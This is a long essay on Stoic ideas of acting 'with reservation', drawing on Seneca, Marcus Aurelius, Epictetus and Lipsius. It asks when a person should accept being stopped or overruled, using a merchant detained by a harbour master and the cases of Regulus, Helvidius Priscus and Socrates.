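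All of this is compatible with working hard to keep the ship afloat. The sage has foreseen resistance, and a person can foresee resistance in order to prepare for it. Seneca uses the formula again in *On Benefits*, when he discusses whether to do a favour for someone who may prove ungrateful. He has just pointed out that people sow, sail, marry and go to war without knowing how things will turn out. If they waited until they were certain of success, he says, life would come to a halt.

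In his essay to Serenus, Seneca warns against both giving up too easily and never giving up. He advises against growing too fond of one's present lot, and describes obstinacy as anxious and unhappy, since Fortune often forces some concession from it. But he thinks caprice is worse, so a merchant who abandoned his voyage on hearing of the complaint, planned another the next day and dropped that one too would have a more serious fault than one who never gave up.

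Seneca's most striking example of composure does not address this question. The emperor Caligula condemned Julius Kanus to death, and Kanus showed no gloom in the ten days before his execution. He was playing draughts when the centurion came for him. He counted the pieces, told his opponent not to claim a win afterwards, and asked the centurion to witness that he was one ahead. His conduct shows how to meet an interruption that has become unavoidable, but not what to do the evening before, when a visit to an official might still change the outcome.

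### From a plan to a promise

The passage in *On Benefits* begins with a dilemma about a gift you have promised to someone who turns out to be ungrateful. If you give it, you give to someone you shouldn't, and if you refuse, you break your word. Seneca answers that the sage's reservation protects him here too, because the sage promised the gift on the condition that nothing would happen to show he ought not to give it.

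Here Seneca extends "prevent" well beyond its use in the voyage example, to cover reasons for not doing what one still could do. Something prevents a voyage by keeping the ship in port, but one can still give to an ungrateful recipient. Some of his other examples are of the same kind. A man promises his daughter in marriage, then learns that the suitor is not a citizen, so the law forbids the match. Another offers to speak for a friend in court, then finds that the case would set a precedent against his own father.

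Other examples are closer to ordinary obstacles. A man has promised to go abroad and hears that robbers are on the road, or he is on his way to an appointment when his son falls ill. He could perhaps hire guards or leave the boy with a nurse, but Seneca says that nobody may accuse him of breaking faith if he stays at home. Seneca does not say that the robbers oblige him to stay, and a traveller who hired guards and went would be doing nothing wrong.

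At one point Seneca says that any change at all in the circumstances frees him to reconsider a promise. Taken literally, this would put an end to promising, since something always changes, but he does not apply it literally. If he has promised an unworthy man a small gift, he will hand it over, twitch his own ear, and accept the loss as a penalty for having spoken too soon. If the gift is large, he will withhold it, and he quotes Maecenas, the adviser of Augustus, who did not want his punishment to cost him ten million sesterces. He says it is mad to keep a mistaken promise regardless of the cost.

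An opponent brings up Zeno, who promised to lend a man five hundred denarii, found out that the man was quite unsuitable, and lent him the money anyway, against the advice of his friends. Seneca replies that loans and gifts have different terms, because a lender can call in his money, whereas a gift is gone at once. He adds that five hundred denarii was a small enough sum to spend on keeping a promise. He is sure that even Zeno would have refused to lend a larger sum, though he gives no evidence for this.

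### "If I can, if I ought, if things remain so-and-so"

Seneca then sets out the unspoken reservations in full. He will go out to dinner in cold weather because he promised to, but not in a snowstorm. He will get up to attend a betrothal before he has digested his food, but not if he has a fever. He will stand bail for a friend, but not for an unlimited amount. In each case he puts up with the smaller trouble, so even the Stoic most lenient about promises did not excuse people at the first difficulty. He sums up the reservations in three short clauses, which serve quite different purposes. Suppose the merchant has promised a buyer in Rhodes to deliver a cargo of oil by a certain day.

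"If I can" excuses him if the ship has sunk. But while the complaint is pending, whether he can sail depends partly on what he does about it tonight. A debtor who promised to pay if he could, but never tried to raise the money, would have a poor excuse for not paying. When Seneca discusses gratitude a little later, he says that he is not to blame for a delay in returning a favour if he lacks the means or the opportunity, but he does not say how hard he must look for them. So "if I can" does not settle how much the merchant must do to remove the obstacle, or rule out bribing the clerk.

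If the merchant's reservation is "if I ought", he may have to stay even when the wind is good and no official is in his way. He ought not to sail if he would carry fever to Rhodes, or if he can leave only by bribing someone. But he cannot learn his duties from the clause, and they may depend on details. Cicero imagines a wise man who has promised to dance in the forum in broad daylight in return for a huge legacy. If he thinks such dancing wrong, he should give up the money and not dance, unless he means to give the money to the state in a grave crisis. Likewise, when a bribed harbour master orders the merchant to stay, "if I ought" does not settle whether he ought to obey.

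Under the condition "if things remain so-and-so", the merchant may withdraw when circumstances change. If the buyer in Rhodes goes bankrupt, he may cancel the voyage, but he may also sail and look for another buyer. The complaint against him is also a change, and perhaps it excuses him for arriving late, as robbers on the road would, but it doesn't oblige him to stop. Seneca does not discuss a promiser who brings about the change himself, such as a merchant who regrets the bargain and gets a friend to lodge a complaint against him. Cicero would probably have disapproved, since he condemned the prisoner from Cannae who contrived to fulfil his oath by a trick.

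### Retreating by stages

Serenus had confessed that he threw himself into public life and went home again as soon as anything upset him. The Stoic Athenodorus had recommended a similar withdrawal, arguing that an innocent man is hardly safe in politics. Seneca thinks that Athenodorus gave in to the times too completely and fled too soon. He accepts that a man may have to retire, but says he should retreat slowly and keep his weapons, because enemies respect those who negotiate while still armed.

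Seneca describes the retreat one step at a time. A citizen who cannot serve in the army should stand for civil office. If he must remain a private person, he can plead for others in court, and if someone forbids him to speak, he can support his fellow citizens silently. If it is dangerous even to enter the forum, he can still be a loyal friend and a sober guest. If he loses his citizenship, he can do the duties of a human being. Seneca also suspects that some people who complain of exclusion have only themselves to blame, because they will serve only as consul. His model is Socrates, who went about Athens encouraging people while thirty tyrants were killing its best citizens.

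Seneca's citizen keeps pursuing the purpose his lost post served, without fighting to get the post back. Similarly, a merchant whose ship cannot leave might send the oil on another vessel or sell it in Piraeus. This is often the sensible response to an obstacle, and it may be what most people would want from "if nothing prevents".

Looking for another outlet is the wrong response to some interruptions. Suppose that the harbour master detains the ship because of the fever, and the merchant leaves it at its mooring but moves his sick crew to a friend's ship that is about to sail. He has complied with the order and defeated its purpose. Seneca's citizen can look for another outlet with a clear conscience because his purpose is to serve other people, which nobody has good reason to stop. The advice assumes that the blocked aim is worth pursuing. Seneca does not indicate how a man should act when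 the person who stops him is right to oppose the aim itself.

### A promise to be stopped

Now suppose the merchant wants to settle the matter beforehand, so he promises the harbour master that he will stay if ordered to and will not slip away first. On Seneca's account, this promise carries silent reservations like any other, so it is not the advance acceptance it appears to be. The merchant will stay if he can, if he ought to, and if things remain as they are. In the morning he hears that the price of oil in Rhodes has doubled, or he becomes convinced that the order is a mistake, and he concludes that he is free to go.

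The promiser also judges the exceptions himself, which makes the difficulty worse. Seneca says everything depends on how much the promiser values the letter of his promise. A merchant with a full hold and a fair wind is badly placed to judge that. His promise still counts for something, as Zeno's did, and he would probably keep it if that meant only a day's delay. But the harbour master wanted the promise for occasions when the merchant has a great deal to gain by leaving, and on those occasions Seneca's promiser excuses himself.

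One might reply that some commitments allow no such exceptions and that Regulus had made one. Seneca admired Regulus, whom the Carthaginians pierced with nails, and says he will no more weep for him than for Hercules, who was burned alive. But in the same essay Seneca advises Serenus never to engage in anything he is not free to retreat from, and a man who followed that advice would not have sworn Regulus's oath.

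The oath holds up well against two of the three reservations. "If I can" did not excuse Regulus, because he was able to return. Nor did "if things remain so-and-so", because he had promised to go back if the senate refused, and it did. The oath also named the one event that would release him, which makes it harder to claim that he silently had others in mind. The merchant could similarly promise to stay "even if the price doubles", and any event he names in this way can no longer surprise him into changing his mind.

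He cannot remove "if I ought" in the same way. Agamemnon's vow was as solemn as any oath, and Cicero says he should have broken it. If Regulus had sworn to open the gates of Rome to the Carthaginians, Cicero would certainly have told him to break his word. Regulus's actual oath still binds him because keeping it means giving up only his own comfort and life, which a Stoic counts among the indifferents. The Stoic theory of value therefore rules out many, but not all, of the excuses that other people would accept. Cicero applies it inconsistently, since he allows the dropsy patient to save himself. The best defense I can offer is that the patient's promise protected nobody, while prisoners on both sides depended on oaths like that of Regulus.

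We have poor evidence of what the Stoics thought a promise was. Brennan observes that promises never appear in the standard lists of the kinds of things people can say, and that the main collection of Stoic fragments contains the word only in a satirist's account of a puzzle about a crocodile. He is inclined to think that the Stoics treated promises like oaths, though he finds the evidence about oaths unclear too. We therefore cannot show from the surviving texts that the Stoics considered an oath exempt from the reservations that Seneca finds in a promise.

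Regulus avoids the charge of judging in his own favour partly because he left the judgment to others. Cicero praises him for putting the question of the exchange to the senate, where he declined to vote, instead of relying on his own opinion. The senate also judged the prisoner from Cannae, who had relied on his own reading of his oath. The merchant could likewise promise that, if he thinks an exception applies, he will stay in port until a magistrate has heard him. He would still have to decide whether to keep that promise, but he could no longer treat his own opinion of the order as a release from it.

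Seneca does describe one surrender without exceptions. The sage regards his property, his body and his life as loans. He looks after them as carefully as a trustee would, and when they must go back to Nature he returns them without hesitation. But Cicero denied that a trustee must always return what he holds, since someone who deposited a sword may have gone mad before asking for it back. The sage can safely commit himself to Nature without exceptions because the Stoics believed that perfect reason governs it, but he has no such assurance about a harbour master.

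The merchant has given his word to a harbour master and then discovers that a rival bribed the man. The promise never bound the merchant if the harbour master is like a pirate, but it still does if he is like the Carthaginians, who were cruel yet held their prisoner under recognised laws of war. Cicero's distinction depends on the standing of the person who receives the promise, not on his conduct, which favours staying in port and appealing to a higher magistrate. But a harbour master who sells his orders may have no more authority to give them than a pirate has to demand a ransom, and Cicero did not discuss a lawful enemy who later becomes a pirate.

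## Epictetus and Marcus Aurelius on people who stand in the way

Regulus had sworn an oath to the Carthaginians, but we have made no promise to most of the people who get in our way. Epictetus and Marcus Aurelius often wrote about such people. Epictetus was a former slave whom anyone in authority could have flogged or banished, while Marcus was an emperor who could do those things to almost anybody. Marcus thanks his tutor Rusticus for sharing a copy of Epictetus's *Discourses* with him.

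### Persuasion, justice and force

Marcus Aurelius gives his fullest advice on people who stand in the way in *Meditations* 6.50. In A. S. L. Farquharson's 1944 translation (*The Meditations of the Emperor Marcus Antoninus*), he tells himself to try to persuade people, but to act even if they are unwilling when justice directs it. If someone resists by force, he should turn to resignation and use the opposition to bring out a different virtue in himself. He should remember that he set out with a reservation and was not aiming at the impossible.

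So he begins by talking, and he does not assume that he will win the argument. Elsewhere he tells himself to change his purpose if someone is there to correct him (4.12). Similarly, he says (8.16) that following a person who corrects you is as consistent with freedom as persisting in your error, because you are still acting on your own judgement. If the merchant stays in port because the harbour master has convinced him that there is fever on board, he has changed his mind and has not been prevented from sailing.

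Marcus holds that if persuasion fails, other people's unwillingness is no reason to abandon an act that justice requires. This is a broad licence for an emperor to give himself, and justice is the only limit he mentions. It gives the merchant less support, because justice permits a voyage to sell oil but hardly requires one. He would have a much better claim to sail over people's objections if Rhodes were starving and he were carrying grain.

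The advice changes when somebody uses force. If guards keep a man from his errand, he can still be patient with them. Marcus mentions the reservation only at this point, after he has tried persuasion, acted against people's wishes and met force. He puts it in the past tense, saying that he *had* set out with one. He recalls it to console himself, not to decide whether to go on.

Translators disagree about whether Marcus achieves his aim when the result he wanted doesn't come about. In Farquharson's version, he had "an aim qualified by a reservation" and does achieve it. Brennan takes Marcus to mean that he wanted both the result and an impulse of the right kind, and that he got the second without the first. In George Long's older translation, republished by Standard Ebooks, Marcus attains his object only "if the things to which thou wast moved are accomplished".

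### Force that could be beaten

Suppose two of the harbour master's porters block the merchant's gangway, and the merchant has twelve sailors. The porters are using force, but they would lose a fight. Marcus does not say in 6.50 whether he means any force or only force that one cannot overcome.

One could argue that Marcus means any force, not only force greater than his own. He attaches no condition about strength, and as commander of the legions he would seldom have met an individual who could overpower him, so advice limited to superior force would have been of little use to him. He also compares life to the wrestling school, where a partner may scratch us or butt us with his head (6.20). We then keep out of that man's way, but we do not treat him as an enemy. In both notes, Marcus could be reminding himself, as a powerful man, not to escalate.

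Marcus provides better evidence for the other side. He says in 6.50 that he was not aiming at the impossible, and porters who would lose a fight do not make sailing impossible. In 8.47 he asks someone distressed at failing to do what seems right why he does not act instead of feeling pain. Marcus tells him not to be distressed only when he objects that something too strong for him is in the way, since the failure is then not his fault. An obstacle he could overcome would not excuse him.

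Marcus does not treat even an obstacle that is "too strong for me" as final. He tells himself not to be ashamed of accepting help, because he has a job to do, like a soldier storming a town (7.7). A lame soldier who cannot climb the wall alone can do so with another man's help. The defenders are presumably using all the force they have, but Marcus does not suggest that the soldier should therefore turn to contentment. In 7.5, he lets himself hand a task to someone who can do it better, unless duty forbids it. Otherwise, he is to do it as well as he can with whatever help he can find.

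Marcus's own conduct is consistent with this. Germanic tribes attacked the empire during his reign, and he wrote at least part of the *Meditations* on campaign. One book bears the name of Carnuntum, his headquarters on the Danube. People often fail to follow their own advice, but it would be strange for him to write down a rule against resisting force while directing a war.

Brennan's account of 6.50 leaves open whether an obstacle alone should end an impulse. He describes the right kind of impulse as one that "extinguishes itself when faced with obstacles" and that does not persist when its object proves impossible. The porters meet only the first condition, because they are an obstacle but have not made the voyage impossible. The second condition fits Marcus better, since he expects to go on acting when people merely oppose him.

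On this reading, acting with reservation neither requires the merchant to give way to the porters nor entitles him to throw them into the harbour. He still has to ask whether they have a right to be there, and whether a cargo of oil is worth a fight in which somebody may drown. Marcus would treat these as questions of justice.

### Overcoming an obstacle and making something else of it

Marcus's most famous remarks on obstacles concern what the mind can do with them. In 4.1 he says that the mind sets out with a reservation and turns whatever opposes it into material for itself, as a strong fire feeds on things that would have put out a little lamp. In 5.20 he says that a hindrance to a given duty becomes a help. Robertson sums this up as "What stands in the way becomes the way". Readers can easily take these remarks as encouragement to push through obstacles and get what they wanted.

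A merchant who persuades the harbour master to let him sail has overcome an obstacle. If his ship stays in port and he spends the day nursing a sick sailor, the obstacle remains, but he has used the delay for a different good act. Marcus usually has the second case in mind, where a person makes use of whatever happens, as a fire burns whatever is thrown on it. He says in 4.1 that the mind adapts itself to what is feasible and has no favourite material, and in 6.50 he speaks of practising a different virtue. In 8.32 he says that if something external blocks an action, and he accepts this good-temperedly and changes course, a new action takes its place and fits equally well into the life he is trying to build.

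Marcus 8.35 is harder to fit. He says that nature gives everything that resists her a place in the order of necessity and makes it part of herself, and that a rational creature can use every obstacle for whatever purpose it has set out upon. This sounds like a promise that the original plan will succeed. Farquharson notes that the Greek is corrupt here, but the claim would be false in any case if it referred to ordinary purposes. On the Stoic view, nature always succeeds because whatever resists her turns out to belong to her plan, but the merchant fails to get his oil to Rhodes if his ship is detained. Acting well is the only purpose that every obstacle can serve.

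Marcus gives a merchant whose ship is detained several reasons to go to see the harbour master, even if the delay offers as good an opportunity for virtue as the voyage does. When something goes wrong, he tells himself to correct its cause if he can, or else to correct the thing itself, and he says that complaining is useless if he can do neither (8.17). He also says that each action should reach its own end as far as it can, with a substitute coming in only after something has blocked it (8.32). And he observes that people often commit injustice by leaving something undone (9.5). An official who let grain rot on the quay while he practised patience would be wronging the people who were waiting to eat it.

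Marcus Aurelius does not want to make a fuss over every nuisance. He says to put down a bitter cucumber and to walk around brambles on the path (*Meditations* 8.50). He adds that one need not ask why the world contains such things.

Marcus's comparison of obstructive people with the weather in 5.20 is more troubling. He says that other people are our closest kin in so far as we must do them good and put up with them. But in so far as they hinder his proper work, they become things indifferent to him, like the sun, the wind or a dangerous animal. The merchant's storm, the thief and the harbour master would then all be indifferent in the same way.

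Obstructive people, wind and animals are alike in one respect, since none of them can damage the merchant's character. Marcus's comparison is safe as long as it is taken no further. A man may shoot a dangerous animal or drive it off, but Marcus does not think he may treat an obstructive senator that way. In the same passage, Marcus keeps the duty to do people good. Without that duty, the comparison could become an excuse for brutality. A reader who kept both in mind would resist the obstruction while still caring what happened to the person behind it.

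In 8.41 Marcus explains what the reservation protects. Anything that obstructs an animal's senses or impulses harms it, and plants have their own kinds of harm. A rational being is harmed by whatever obstructs its reason, so obstacles can harm a person only if he strives without reservation. If he has allowed for the common lot, an obstacle has not yet hurt or even hindered him. Fire, steel, tyrants and abuse cannot touch the mind, which Marcus compares to a sphere. The passage concerns what failure does to the person who fails, and being protected from that harm does not require him to stop striving, just as wearing armour does not require a soldier to stand still.

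### The bather and the donkey

Epictetus presents a similar idea to beginners in *The Handbook*. He advises someone going to the public baths to picture people splashing, pushing and insulting one another, and some of them stealing. The bather should tell himself that he intends both to bathe and to keep his will in accordance with nature. If something then stops him from bathing, he can remind himself that this was not all he wanted, and that he will fail in his other aim too if he loses his temper.

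Brennan treats the second aim as an impulse about impulses. The man wants to wash, and he also wants to be someone whose wants respond sensibly to events. If he keeps demanding a bath he cannot have, he upsets himself today and makes his character a little less flexible in the future.

A splashed bather need not go home. He can move to a quieter corner, ask the other man to stop, or run after a thief who has taken his clothes, as long as he does not fly into a rage. His second aim, to keep his will in accordance with nature, limits how he may resist. Few people can brawl in a bath-house with an untroubled mind, so the need to stay calm rules out most fighting, but a cold-blooded man might stay calm even while holding a rival's head under the water. Epictetus would say that this man's will was not in accordance with nature, and he would have to appeal to justice to explain why.

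In the fragment that Marcus copied out (11.37), Epictetus says that impulses should be with reservation, have our neighbours' welfare in view and be in proportion to what things are worth. A slight impulse is right for a bath because a bath is worth little, but the same rule allows a more determined effort when other people's welfare depends on the outcome. A beginner who overlooks this rule might find another reason to give way in the *Handbook*'s advice to use impulse lightly as well as with reservation, since a man who wants things only slightly will not fight hard for them.

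Epictetus's clearest advice to yield comes in *Discourses* 4.1, a lecture on freedom. Roman soldiers could commandeer animals from civilians, and they often abused the power. Epictetus tells his students to treat the body like a loaded donkey, which they may keep for as long as they are allowed. If a soldier seizes it, they should let it go without resisting or grumbling (4.1.79). If they resist, they will get a beating and lose the donkey anyway. They should give up the things that serve the body even more readily, as they would the donkey's saddle and barley.

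Since the donkey stands for the body, Epictetus is preparing his students for things like illness, arrest and death. But his reason for not resisting the soldier is that the owner would be beaten and lose the donkey anyway. That holds when the soldier is stronger than the owner or has comrades nearby. If the soldier is drunk and alone, and the owner has three brothers with him, resistance might save the donkey without anyone being beaten. The reason then no longer applies, and Epictetus does not say here what the owner should do.

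The owner might misjudge his chances. In *The Golden Ass*, a Latin novel written a generation or so after Epictetus, Apuleius describes a gardener who fights a soldier to keep his donkey and wins. The gardener takes the soldier's sword and hides in a friend's house, but other soldiers find him, the magistrates imprison him, and the soldier gets the donkey. An owner who asks whether he can win ought to consider what will happen after the fight as well as the fight itself. Even so, some owners would keep their donkeys and escape punishment.

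Epictetus also gives a reason for yielding that applies even if resistance would succeed. In a passage Brennan quotes from later in the same lecture, Epictetus says that using force against someone stronger, meaning God, is foolish, but "long before that I am unjust" (4.1.101). God gave a man the things he has and may take them back, so a man who kept them against God's will would be keeping what was not his.

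If the soldier is acting for God, then, the owner would be wrong to resist even if he could win. Epictetus comes close to saying this in the *Handbook*, where he tells a man who has lost his estate to say that he has given it back. When the man protests that a bad person took it, Epictetus asks why it matters by whose hands the giver demanded it. This advice is for someone who has already lost his property. As a rule about obstacles it would be disastrous, because every thief could claim to be collecting on God's behalf. In the same chapter, Epictetus says that for as long as God lets us keep our possessions, we should look after them the way travellers look after an inn. Until the struggle is over, the owner knows that the soldier wants the donkey, but not whether God wants him to lose it.

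### Helvidius Priscus and the emperor

Epictetus did not think his students should do whatever a powerful man told them. His example in *Discourses* 1.2 is Helvidius Priscus, a Roman senator and Stoic who quarrelled with the emperor Vespasian in the 70s CE. Vespasian sent word to Helvidius not to attend the Senate. Helvidius replied that the emperor could remove him from the Senate, but that as long as he was a member he had to go. Vespasian told him he could attend if he kept quiet. Helvidius agreed, provided nobody asked for his opinion. Vespasian said that he himself was obliged to ask, and Helvidius answered that he was then obliged to say what seemed right.

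Vespasian then threatened to kill Helvidius. Helvidius asked when he had ever claimed to be immortal, and said that it was Vespasian's part to kill and his own to die without trembling. Vespasian eventually banished him and had him put to death.

Helvidius refuses to stay away from the senate when the emperor asks him to, but he grants that the emperor may expel him. Both responses rest on the duties of his office, since a senator has to attend and give his opinion when the presiding officer calls on him, and a man who is no longer a senator does not. Helvidius would even accept silence if, under the ordinary procedure, nobody called on him, but he will not keep the office and stop performing its duties to please someone.

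Helvidius makes no attempt to prevent his expulsion, whether by bribing the emperor's friends or by toning down his speeches. But he has not agreed in advance to stop when ordered to, and he would not leave unless Vespasian removed him. An official who wanted to halt him would have to use formal powers and take responsibility for using them, which may have been what Helvidius wanted.

The merchant cannot use this argument, because nobody appointed him to carry oil, and so he has no public duty to sail if the harbour master asks him to stay. The harbour master is better placed to use it. Suppose he has detained a ship with fever on board, and the governor, who has money in the cargo, privately asks him to let it leave. He could reply that the governor may dismiss him, but that as long as he is harbour master the ship will stay.

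Someone asked what good Helvidius did, since he was only one man. Epictetus answered that Helvidius did what the purple stripe does for a toga, standing out and setting a fine example to the rest. He added that Vespasian would not have bothered to keep a more timid man out of the Senate. Such a man would have sat there like a jug, or said whatever he knew the emperor wanted to hear.

### The captain's call and the general's signal

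In other passages Epictetus describes people who have decided beforehand that they will stop. In the seventh chapter of the *Handbook*, a passenger goes ashore for water while his ship is in harbour. He may pick up a shellfish or a bulb, but he must keep looking back at the ship in case the captain calls. If the captain does, he must drop everything and run, or the crew will tie him up and throw him aboard like a sheep. In life, Epictetus says, we may have a wife and child instead of a shellfish and a bulb, and we must leave them too when the captain calls. An old man should not go far from the ship, in case he misses the call.

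Readers usually take the call to be death. Whatever it is, the passenger meets both requirements of advance acceptance, because he will obey the call and does nothing to avoid hearing it. He could easily have arranged to be out of earshot, like the merchant who leaves before dawn, but he keeps listening, and if he is old and slow he stays close to the ship. He may enjoy the beach, but not in a way that would make him hard to recall.

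The passenger accepts all this because he has taken passage on the ship. He is ashore only briefly, with the captain's leave, and he wants to reach the ship's destination. The call interrupts his walk on the beach but serves his purpose in coming aboard. Epictetus also mentions the ropes, which give the passenger the same sort of reason to obey as the soldier's fists gave the donkey's owner. That reason would disappear if he could outrun the crew, but his reason for boarding would remain as long as he still wanted to make the voyage.

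A soldier's commitment is stricter because he cannot back out when he no longer wants to go. In *Discourses* 1.9, Epictetus imagines students who are tired of the body and its needs, and of robbers, law courts and tyrants, and who ask whether they may leave life and return to the gods. He tells them to stay where God has stationed them until God signals their release from service. Later in the first book, he says that if God sounds the retreat, as he did for Socrates, one must obey him as one would a general (*The Discourses of Epictetus, with the Encheridion and Fragments*, 1.29). Epictetus rules out leaving for a trivial reason or out of cowardice.

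The soldier has accepted a post, and Epictetus elsewhere compares this commitment to the oath of loyalty that Roman soldiers swore to the emperor (1.14). He must stay until he hears the signal, however unpleasant the place becomes, and then he must leave. Marcus copied out the passage behind this idea from Plato's *Apology*, in which Socrates says that a man should stay where his commander has posted him and think of nothing, not even death, before dishonour (7.45). Such a soldier will resist almost anyone who tries to move him, but will give way at once to the person entitled to do so.

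A soldier who waits for the signal to retreat must be able to recognise it. In an army, a trumpeter sounds a call that the men know, although an enemy who learned it could clear the field by playing it. God has no trumpeter, and the students in 1.9 would have been glad to take any piece of bad luck as the signal. Epictetus rules out some things as signals, but he gives no test for telling a real one from a false one. He can leave this vague because nobody can forge an order from Zeus for long. The merchant has more need of a test, because a rival can bribe the harbour master who gives him orders.

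### Socrates in prison

Socrates is Epictetus's example of someone who heard the signal, and he is also the clearest case of a man who accepted an interruption he could have escaped. An Athenian court had condemned him to death. In Plato's *Crito*, his friend Crito visits him in prison and tells him that escape would cost little, that other friends have brought money, and that people in Thessaly would take him in. Epictetus retells the story near the end of *Discourses* 4.1 and agrees that Socrates could have got away.

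The donkey's owner lets go because he would lose if he resisted. Socrates probably could have escaped, so he needed another reason to stay in prison. According to Epictetus, running away would have been shameful, and Socrates wanted to save the part of himself that grows through just actions and perishes through unjust ones, rather than his body. Epictetus compares him to a good actor, who keeps his reputation by stopping at the right time. When someone asks what would become of Socrates's children, Epictetus replies with the question Socrates put to Crito: if friends would look after them when he went to Thessaly, would they not do so when he went to the underworld?

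This explains why Socrates would refuse to escape if escape was unjust, but not why it was unjust. Epictetus says only that Socrates put the law above everything else, but Plato gives the argument. Socrates imagines the laws of Athens reminding him that he has lived under them for seventy years, brought up children in the city and hardly ever left it, although he was always free to move away with his property. By staying, he agreed to abide by the city's judgements. At his trial he declined to propose exile as his penalty, so if he ran away now, he would be secretly taking what he had refused to ask for.

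The laws also say that a citizen must either persuade the city or do what it commands. Marcus too advises trying persuasion first, but he then advises acting against people's will when justice requires it. Socrates had his chance to persuade the jury and failed, and he does not think this leaves him free to defeat the verdict by other means. His agreement therefore covers both parts of advance acceptance. He could argue freely before the court decided, but afterwards he had to comply and could not flee.

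Socrates did not always obey the people in charge. When the thirty tyrants ordered him to help arrest Leon of Salamis, whom they wanted to kill, he went home instead. Marcus mentions this refusal (7.66), and Epictetus describes it just before the story of the prison. At his trial Socrates also said that he would disobey if the jury released him on condition that he give up philosophy. He would let the city kill him, but he would not do wrong at its command or abandon the work he believed a god had given him.

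Helvidius draws the line in nearly the same place as Socrates. Both men put up with what others do to them but refuse orders to act against their duty. They could therefore accept one order to stop and refuse another. Socrates would not stop philosophising because he thought that would be deserting a post, but he stayed in his cell because he thought leaving would break an agreement. He had decided what he owed before each order came, and he could not otherwise have told which orders to accept.

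### Whether this makes people passive

Critics have often complained that an ethic like this suits tyrants. Hegel wrote in *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that the Stoic aims to be free whether on the throne or in chains. Marcus was an emperor and Epictetus had been a slave, so they illustrate the two cases. If chains do not make a man's life worse, he seems to have little reason to break them. The Stoics apply the same doctrine to other people, so he also seems to have little reason to free them.

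The texts offer the critic much support. Marcus says that everything happens justly (4.10), and that we should accept our troubles as we would a doctor's prescriptions (5.8). Epictetus tells a householder that it is better for his slave to be bad than for himself to be unhappy. He also denies that philosophers teach people to despise kings, and says that a king may take his body, property and reputation (*Discourses* 1.29). This reply might well suggest that philosophers are no threat to a king.

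In the same passage, the king demands control over his subject's opinions as well as his body, and Epictetus asks who gave him that power. The king cannot get it because, as the *Handbook* explains, whoever can give or take away what a man wants is that man's master, and a man who has stopped wanting such things has no master. Vespasian offered Helvidius his life in return for silence, but Helvidius did not value his life enough to accept. Rulers depend on threats to make people cooperate, so a senator who does not mind exile is much harder to manage.

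Marcus's further answer is that accepting one's own losses is quite different from neglecting other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he measures the common good partly in things like food, although food is an indifferent. A Stoic who meets a hungry man should feed him, not just tell him that hunger is unimportant. Marcus thinks of the whole world as a city and calls anyone who does nothing for its common purpose seditious (9.23). If an official steals grain meant for the hungry, a citizen of that city has a reason to oppose him, even though the theft has not harmed the citizen's own happiness.

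Marcus also admired people who did more than speak their minds. He thanks his friend Severus for teaching him about Helvidius and Thrasea, another senator who died for defying an emperor, and about Cato and Brutus (1.14). Cato fought Julius Caesar in a civil war, and Brutus helped to assassinate him. Remarkably for an emperor, Marcus was grateful to have learned about these men, and he can hardly have thought that a good man always gives way to whoever holds power.

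These examples refute the claim that Stoics must be passive, but they do not fully answer the worry, because a tyrant can survive the resistance of a few admirable men if he is prepared to kill them. Helvidius and Socrates refused to cooperate, but neither organised others to refuse. Epictetus praises Helvidius for the example he set and does not suggest that he should have tried to win a majority in the Senate.

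Helvidius was also fortunate in his role. Epictetus says that we are actors in a play who must perform well whatever part we are given, whether magistrate or poor man, and that someone else chooses the parts. Helvidius's part as a senator obliged him to stand up to Vespasian, but most Romans would have said that a slave's part was to obey. Marcus could reply that every human being is also a citizen of the world, and Epictetus reminds an impatient slave-owner that his slave is his brother and a descendant of Zeus (*Discourses* 1.13). Yet Epictetus asks the owner only to be patient. In the lecture on freedom he describes a slave who longs for his release, gets it, and then has to flatter rich men for his dinner and wishes he were a slave again. Epictetus had been a slave himself, and he may have been right that some freedmen were miserable, but the story would have given a slave little encouragement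 to run away.

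## Lipsius, Descartes and Leibniz on accepting the past and acting on the future

A slave who has taught himself not to want freedom won't be disappointed at lacking it, but few people would call him happy. The Roman playwright Terence advised, "Since you cannot do what you will, will what you can". In the early fifth century, Augustine asked in *City of God* (14.25) whether a man who forces himself to follow this advice is happy or just "patiently wretched".

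Augustine thought that no mortal could escape the problem. A man who wants to live must still die, so he does not live as he wishes. If he stops wishing to live, he no longer loves his life, and nobody has a happy life without loving it. If he loves it as it deserves, he must want it to last forever. Augustine concluded that only an eternal life can be happy.

A Stoic would reply that Augustine's man is wretched only because he still mistakes an indifferent for a good, and that a happy life does not become happier by lasting longer. The reply is consistent, but it will satisfy only people who already accept the Stoic theory of value.

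The Stoic can also object that Terence's line does not describe how he behaves. Chrysippus pursued health as long as the future was unclear, and did not limit his wishes in advance to what was easy to get. A merchant who stops wanting to sail after his ship has sunk is only accepting what has happened, but if he stops as soon as he hears of a complaint, he avoids disappointment by ensuring that he fails, and Augustine's description fits him rather well.

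So it matters a great deal when a person stops trying. Justus Lipsius, René Descartes and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz all borrowed from the Stoics, but each gave a different account of when to stop.

### Lipsius and the patient who still breathes

Lipsius published *On Constancy* in 1584, when the Low Countries had been fighting Spain for more than fifteen years. In the dialogue, a young Lipsius is travelling to Vienna to escape the troubles and stops at Liège, where he talks to an older friend, Langius. Langius argues that God sends public disasters, that they are necessary and useful, and that they are neither very serious nor new. He says that fighting necessity is bound to fail, and compares people who resist providence to a man who ties his boat to a rock, hauls on the rope, and thinks he is pulling the rock towards him.

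In chapter 22 the young man concludes that if his country's troubles come from fate, and nobody can overcome fate, he may as well sit with his hands clasped and leave everything to God. Langius rebukes him and gives Chrysippus's reply to the lazy argument, using the doctor example and adding a political one. If the country is fated to survive, people are also fated to fight for it, so anyone who wants to reach harbour must row. If it is fated to perish, that will also happen through human causes, such as quarrels between nobles and commoners or distrust among generals.

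This is hard to reconcile with what Langius said two chapters earlier, when he compared us to passengers who can walk up and down a ship without affecting its course. He said that our part is to be willing or to resist, not to bring anything about. A passenger like that has no reason to row. Lipsius probably meant only that nobody can defeat God's decree, which is compatible with our helping to carry it out, but the comparison with rowing makes the point much better.

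Langius also asks people who think they already know the decree, "Who are you to know?" He says the present trouble may be a fatal disease or only a passing disturbance, so the young man should help, and hope as long as the patient breathes.

However, if sure and clear symptoms show that the change will be fatal, Langius advises against fighting the gods. His model is Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, who saw that resistance to the tyrant Peisistratus was useless. Solon put his weapons outside his door, said that he had helped his country in word and deed, and went home. Langius does not regard this as despair, because lost freedom can revive. He even thinks Varro, the consul who fled from the battle of Cannae, was braver than his colleague Paullus, who died there, since the Senate thanked Varro for not giving up on the republic.

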